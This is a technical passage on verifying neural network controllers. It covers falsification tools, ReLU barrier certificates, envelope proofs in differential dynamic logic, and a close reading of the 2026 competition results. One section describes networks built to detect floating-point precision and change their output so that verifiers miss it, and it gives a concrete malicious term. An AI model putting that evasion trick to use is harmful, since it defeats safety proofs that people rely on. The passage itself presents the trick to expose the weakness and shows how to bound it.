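| Robot arm with neural controller | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 s |
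| Epidemic with 6 nodes | 21.8 s | over 1 hour | 3.4 s |
| Epidemics with 7 to 10 nodes | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

Vibecheck outperformed Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system. Hyperlyve had little or no advantage in finding a first violation of a poor candidate, which usually took every tool about 2 s. Its advantage could be large for nearly valid candidates. On the robot arm, Hyperlyve found a violation in 13.2 s, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 s. Hyperlyve can also continue searching until it has found a violation in every faulty region, which gives the training program more to learn from. It found 221 violations in 11.8 s for an early Lorenz candidate.

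The setup favored Hyperlyve in two ways, even though it ran on a 64-core processor while the other two tools had a graphics processor. First, the certificates were trained with Hyperlyve in the loop and had few regions, only 107 to 184 for the epidemics with 7 to 10 nodes in the search experiment. Second, all the tools had to work with a hole of radius 0.000001 around the resting point, while the two-stage method normally excludes a radius of about 0.1. Bounding V and the dynamics together gets harder near the resting point, so the tiny hole may explain some of the timeouts.

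### Exact checks of ReLU barrier functions

A barrier function needs fewer checks, because only the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0, matters. Ren and colleagues point out that some earlier methods assign the ReLU a slope at its kink, and that this lacks mathematical rigor. A small example shows the danger. The network

h(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x)

computes x, so its safe set is x ≥ 0. If software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, it calculates a gradient of 0 at the boundary. The test ∇h·f ≥ 0 then passes for any plant, including x' = -1, which leaves the set immediately.

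Ren and colleagues use tangent cones instead. The tangent cone at a boundary point contains the directions in which the state can move without immediately leaving the set. The cone is a half-space where the boundary is flat, and it depends on all the adjoining pieces at a corner. By a classical theorem, every run that starts in the set stays in it if and only if the motion at each boundary point lies in the tangent cone at that point.

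An earlier exact method had to examine every combination of linear regions that meet at the boundary, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Ren and colleagues show that checking each region separately is enough. In every region that contains a full-dimensional part of the boundary, the dot product of the certificate's gradient and the system's velocity must be nonnegative along that part. Corners need no extra test because the velocity varies continuously. If the inequality failed at a corner for one region's gradient, it would also fail at nearby points on that region's part of the boundary.

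For the two-neuron loop, suppose the controller acts continuously and the actuator has its real lag. The box |x| ≤ 1.9, |y| ≤ 1 is not a safe set, because at x = 1.9 and y = 0 the state moves outward at a rate of 0.95. Tilting two sides slightly solves the problem. For z = x + 0.001y, the fast terms cancel:

z' = 0.5x + u

The function h = min(1.9 - |z|, 1 - |y|) is piecewise affine, and its safe set is a rectangle in z and y. At z = 1.9, x is at most 1.901 and u is -1, so z decreases. At y = 1, y' = -1000(1 - u), which is never positive. The other two sides are mirror images, so four inequalities prove safety for all time.

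Ren and colleagues' algorithm finds one region on the boundary with interval bounds, then moves from neighbor to neighbor until it has covered a connected boundary. It passes the inequality for each region to a logic solver or an optimizer. Since the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation proves that the set is not invariant and the certificate is wrong. Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can refute ReLU barrier certificates. A valid certificate could fail the earlier sufficient conditions, so failing them did not prove that a certificate was wrong.

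### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that solved Robertson's problem with a conservation law, uses differential dynamic logic. This logic represents a hybrid system as a program that combines assignments, choices and differential equations, and a formula can state that a property holds after every run of the program. For a sampled control loop, the program repeats two steps in which the controller picks u and then the plant moves for one control period. To prove safety for any number of repetitions, the user supplies an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after each repetition and implies safety. The invariant plays the same role as a barrier function.

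A network with thousands of weights would make the formulas unmanageable. The user can instead leave the network out and prove safety for every controller whose output stays within certain limits, called an envelope. For the two-neuron loop with an instantaneous actuator, the invariant can be |x| ≤ 1.9, with this envelope:

- u is always between -1 and 1;
- if x ≥ 1.7, then u ≤ -0.95;
- if x ≤ -1.7, then u ≥ 0.95.

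The proof doesn't require solving the differential equation. Within the invariant, x changes at a rate of at most 0.5 × 1.9 + 1 = 1.95, so it moves at most 0.195 in 0.1 s. A run that starts a period with |x| below 1.7 therefore stays below 1.9. If x starts the period at 1.7 or more, u is at most -0.95, so x' is at most zero at x = 1.9 and x cannot cross that value. The same argument applies to negative values. All the constants are rational and the remaining formulas contain only real arithmetic, which is decidable.

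The remaining condition involves only the network, whose output must stay within the envelope for every x in [-1.9, 1.9]. The two-neuron controller outputs exactly -1 for x ≥ 1 and 1 for x ≤ -1, so it satisfies the limits. For a larger network, a tool such as α,β-CROWN can check the limits without a model of the plant. After retraining, only this check has to be repeated.

Clavière and colleagues doubted that engineers can usually derive a requirement for a neural network alone. An envelope is such a requirement, derived from the plant instead of the training data. Someone still has to find the invariant and the limits, which is harder for a nonlinear plant with many state variables. A narrow envelope may also reject a safe network. This envelope does not guarantee convergence either. A controller that always outputs -0.95 for x ≥ 1.7 satisfies it, but the loop can then stay at x = 1.9 forever.

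## Checking what a reported proof covers

Anyone who wants to rely on a "verified" result has to compare the initial set, timing, property and equations that the tool analyzed with those of the loop that will run. The 2026 competition on neural network control systems is good practice material because the developers published their settings with their results.

### What the competition measured

In the competition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same 64-core server, using 12 benchmarks, some of which have several instances with different controllers or starting values. The code is public. The organizers do not rank the tools, and they acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks may favor some tools. The developers tuned their own tools for each benchmark, and the running times do not include the search for settings that work.

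| Tool | Instances reported | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14, one of them for a reduced initial set | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If we exclude immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, 14 of the 23 instances were each proved for the full initial set by at least one tool, and violations were found in seven others. The other two, spacecraft docking and CartPole, remain unresolved.

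The benchmarks and hardware were the same as in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems*). The results of the four returning tools hardly changed, but some running times did. JuliaReach's time for the single pendulum fell from 11 s to 4 s, while CORA's time to find the violation in the airplane benchmark rose from 2.7 s to 6.8 s. Because one tool's time can more than double between years on the same server, a twofold difference between tools is weak evidence that one is faster.

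The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyze much larger networks in isolation.

### The initial set

Developers report partial proofs differently. CORA's results list CartPole as verified, with an asterisk for the reduced initial set. JuliaReach's proofs for the quadrotor and docking also cover only reduced initial sets, but its developers list both as "unknown". A reader who compares only these labels would mistake CORA's partial proof for a full one and overlook JuliaReach's partial proofs.

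A violation found in part of the initial region also counts for the full region, because the starting states that lead to it belong to both. In 2025, NNV analyzed only part of the airplane's initial region, which was enough to show that the airplane violates its property.

### Sampled or continuous feedback

The single pendulum shows how much timing can matter. Its angle θ from the upright position obeys

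θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T

where T is the torque that the network sets every 0.05 s. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. The sampled loop meets this requirement, but the continuous run that immrax found, which starts from the upper corner of the initial set, has not reached the safe range by 0.5 s.

The two-neuron loop can also do worse when its controller reacts immediately. If the actuator responds instantly and x starts at 1, sampling every 0.1 s brings x down to 0.349 after 2 s, while continuous feedback brings it only to 0.368. The sampled loop therefore meets a requirement that x be below 0.36 by then, and the continuous loop does not. This happens because, while x is falling, a held input is based on an older, larger x and so pushes harder.

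The attitude control benchmark is harder to interpret. A rigid body with six state variables must avoid a small box of states for 3 s, and the three tools that model sampling proved that it does. The 2026 report lists immrax's result as falsified in its results table but as verified in its text. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction, and its discussion section says immrax found a counterexample. The benchmark description also says the aim is to show that the specification does not hold. The developers describe a concrete failing run for the pendulum but none for attitude control, so a reader would have to rerun the published code or ask for the trajectory to check the result.

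A third possibility is a plant in discrete time. The competition also defines discrete versions of its benchmarks, using Euler's method with one step per control period. For the two-neuron loop, this would turn the actuator equation into

y⁺ = -99y + 100u

If u stays at -1, y in the model jumps from 0 to -100 and then to 9,800, although the real actuator settles at -1. A result about such a model does not apply to the original plant.

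### The property

For 40 s, the spacecraft in the docking benchmark must keep its speed at or below 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is its distance from the target. Speed and distance both involve square roots, but network verifiers most commonly work with linear conditions, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). VNN-LIB, the standard format for such conditions, has supported nonlinear ones only since its second version, which Ladner and colleagues introduced in the 2026 competition for network verifiers. The control competition still keeps its specifications in a plain text file, so people have to check by hand that a tool received the right property.

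If a tool accepts only linear conditions, the analyst can often give it a stricter property that implies the original. For docking, let p and q be the spacecraft's two coordinates relative to the target, and v and w its velocities along them. The following conditions are enough:

|v| ≤ 0.1414 + 0.001027(p + q)

|w| ≤ 0.1414 + 0.001027(p + q)

These conditions imply the speed limit because the speed is at most √2 times the larger of |v| and |w|, and d is at least (p + q)/√2. Every state in the initial set satisfies them. They also exclude some states that the speed limit allows, such as fast motion along a single axis, so a run can violate them without exceeding the limit.

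It is unclear whether the nonlinear condition makes docking difficult to verify, as Sasaki and colleagues suggest. CORA's developers report that simulated runs look stable while the enclosure "explodes over time", and a simpler condition would not stop that growth. JuliaReach's proof for the smaller initial set used the original condition, so the tool could handle the formula.

### Choices and disturbances

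In VerticalCAS, the tools fixed the pilot's acceleration with one rule at a time, so their proofs do not cover other sequences of choices. For initial climb rates of -25.5 and -28.5, they found violations even with the middle acceleration, so the requirement fails at those rates as well as at -22.5.

A tool could cover every choice by treating the acceleration as unknown between the smallest and largest permitted values. Under the advisory "do not climb", these limits differ by 2.7 feet per second squared. If the pilot kept accelerating for all ten steps, the possible altitudes would spread over 134 feet. The network might then issue different advisories for different parts of that range, and the tool would have to follow each advisory.

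Disturbances need the same check. The unicycle benchmark allows an error of up to 0.0001 in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers model this error as an unknown constant, so their proof does not cover an error that changes during the run. If the controller does not correct the error, it can change the speed by at most 0.001 over 10 s. A change this small is probably harmless, but the developers also report that simulated runs reach the goal only at the last moment.

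### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds the result of each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a small example. The sum

2^24 + 1 - 2^24

is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot store 2^24 + 1. Changing the order to 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next, so even a single input may not have a single output.

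Researchers have exploited differences between the real-valued network and the deployed one to make verification fail. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict the guarantees of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that detect the precision or order of operations and change their behavior in response. None of the verifiers they tested caught this change. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because it would still have analyzed the real-valued network rather than the deployed one.

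The same trick works on a controller. Suppose someone adds this term to the output of the two-neuron controller:

5 - 5((2^24 + 1) - 2^24)

It is zero in real arithmetic, so every proof about the loop remains valid, but in single precision it is 5, and every run from the initial set passes x = 2 within 0.4 s.

Accidental rounding errors are usually far smaller. In the original two-neuron controller they are around 10^-7, while the requirement |x| < 2 would survive an error of 0.2 in u at every sample. An analyst can therefore bound the rounding error, add it to u as an unknown disturbance and repeat the closed-loop proof. The bound has to hold for every order of operations. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, the error is at most about

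(n - 1) × 6 × 10^-8 × (the sum of their absolute values)

in any order, as long as the hardware rounds to the nearest number. For the three numbers in the malicious term, this gives an error of up to 4, which the factor of 5 turns into 20. With that much uncertainty in u, the proof fails, as it should.

Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, without a model of the mathematical library, ESBMC decided 162 tasks correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous kind of error, declaring 10 false properties true.

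A proof may also not cover the original network, because verifiers usually read a version converted to the exchange format ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this conversion is largely manual and unverified. Comparing the two networks' outputs on many inputs can expose mistakes but cannot prove there are none.

A "falsified" result also needs checking, because a counterexample in real arithmetic may disappear when the deployed network runs. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues reran each counterexample reported in the 2026 competition for network verifiers, using one fixed version of the ONNX software. Each counterexample's input had to meet the specification's input constraints exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organizers did not use the result against tools that claimed a proof. For a control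 loop, the analyst should rerun the failing trajectory with the deployed controller code and a validated solver for the plant.

### Errors in the plant model and the sensors

Even a perfect proof about the deployed controller depends on the equations used to model the plant. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017), which deals with conventional digital controllers, distinguishes imprecision in the controller's implementation from imprecision in the plant model.

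The competition's plants are simplified on purpose. The pendulum has no friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1, and the airplane has a mass of 1. Both networks receive the exact state. These simplifications are fine for comparing tools, but a proof about such a model is not evidence about a real pendulum or aircraft.

Suppose the true drift in the two-neuron loop is 0.75x instead of 0.5x. The run from 1.5 then reaches 2.08 after 2 s, even though the proof for the original equations is correct. If the true drift is 0.7x, the same run stays below 1.72 for 2 s but keeps rising. The finite-time requirement still holds, but a convergence certificate based on the original equations would be wrong.

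To cover this uncertainty, the analyst can replace 0.5 with an interval such as [0.4, 0.6] and prove the property for every value in it. This widens the enclosures, and someone still has to justify the interval with measurements of the real plant.

Simple transcription errors matter as well. Sasaki and colleagues describe a VerticalCAS advisory as a climb of at least 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. They probably mean feet per minute. Their text also says the time until the aircraft meet falls by one every second, but the printed equation adds one. CORA's plots suggest its code counts down correctly. The unicycle benchmark requires subtracting 20 from each network output before it reaches the plant, and a tool that skipped this step would analyze a different controller.

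A proof needs separate bounds for sensor errors and delays. If each command in the two-neuron loop took effect one period late and the input were zero until then, x would rise from 1.5 to 1.577 before the first correction. Camera-based controllers are harder to cover. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% across the whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

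### Finding the cause of an "unknown" result

The analyst should first look for a real violation by simulating from the corners of the initial set as well as from random points. If no run fails, the next step is to find where the enclosure grows. It is most informative to change one thing at a time and compare the enclosure's width with the spread of simulated runs, because the true reachable set may be growing too.

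The table applies this to the two-neuron loop with an instantaneous actuator. The verifier passes only the range of u to the plant analysis, whose proof covers 7 of the 20 periods. Growth factors are for the middle piece of the controller, except when u is fixed.

| Test | Result in the two-neuron loop | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Make the initial set ten times narrower | The final width also falls tenfold | If the width hardly falls, each step adds a fixed error, such as a solver remainder |
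| Run the plant with a fixed input | The width grows 2.7-fold in 2 s, as in simulations | Faster growth points to the plant solver |
| Bound the network alone over [0.5, 1.5] | The range of u is exact | A range much wider than sampled outputs points to the network bounds |
| Halve the solver's time step | No change, because the plant solution is exact | A narrower enclosure points to the solver's step error |
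| Halve the control period | Growth over 2 s changes only from 17.5-fold to 18.7-fold | A large increase points to a fixed loss at every sample |
| Pass on u as a function of x | The width shrinks to 0.35 times its initial value | If the growth remains, the cause lies elsewhere |

Only the last change removes the growth, so the growth comes from losing the link between u and x. A proof for a different control period would apply to a different loop, so changing the period is useful only for diagnosis. With the real actuator and a solver that uses Euler's method in plain interval arithmetic, the fixed-input test would already fail, because each step would make the interval for y 1.5 times as wide.

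The same tests could help settle the disagreement about docking. Its plant is linear, so with a fixed input the enclosure should stay close to the simulated runs. If it does, the analyst can bound the outputs of the controller (two layers of 256 tanh neurons) over the initial set and compare the bounds with sampled outputs. The analyst could also double the permitted speed. If the proof then succeeds, the original safety margin was too narrow for the tool's precision. If the enclosure still explodes, the analyst should look at the network bounds and at how the tool combines them with the plant.
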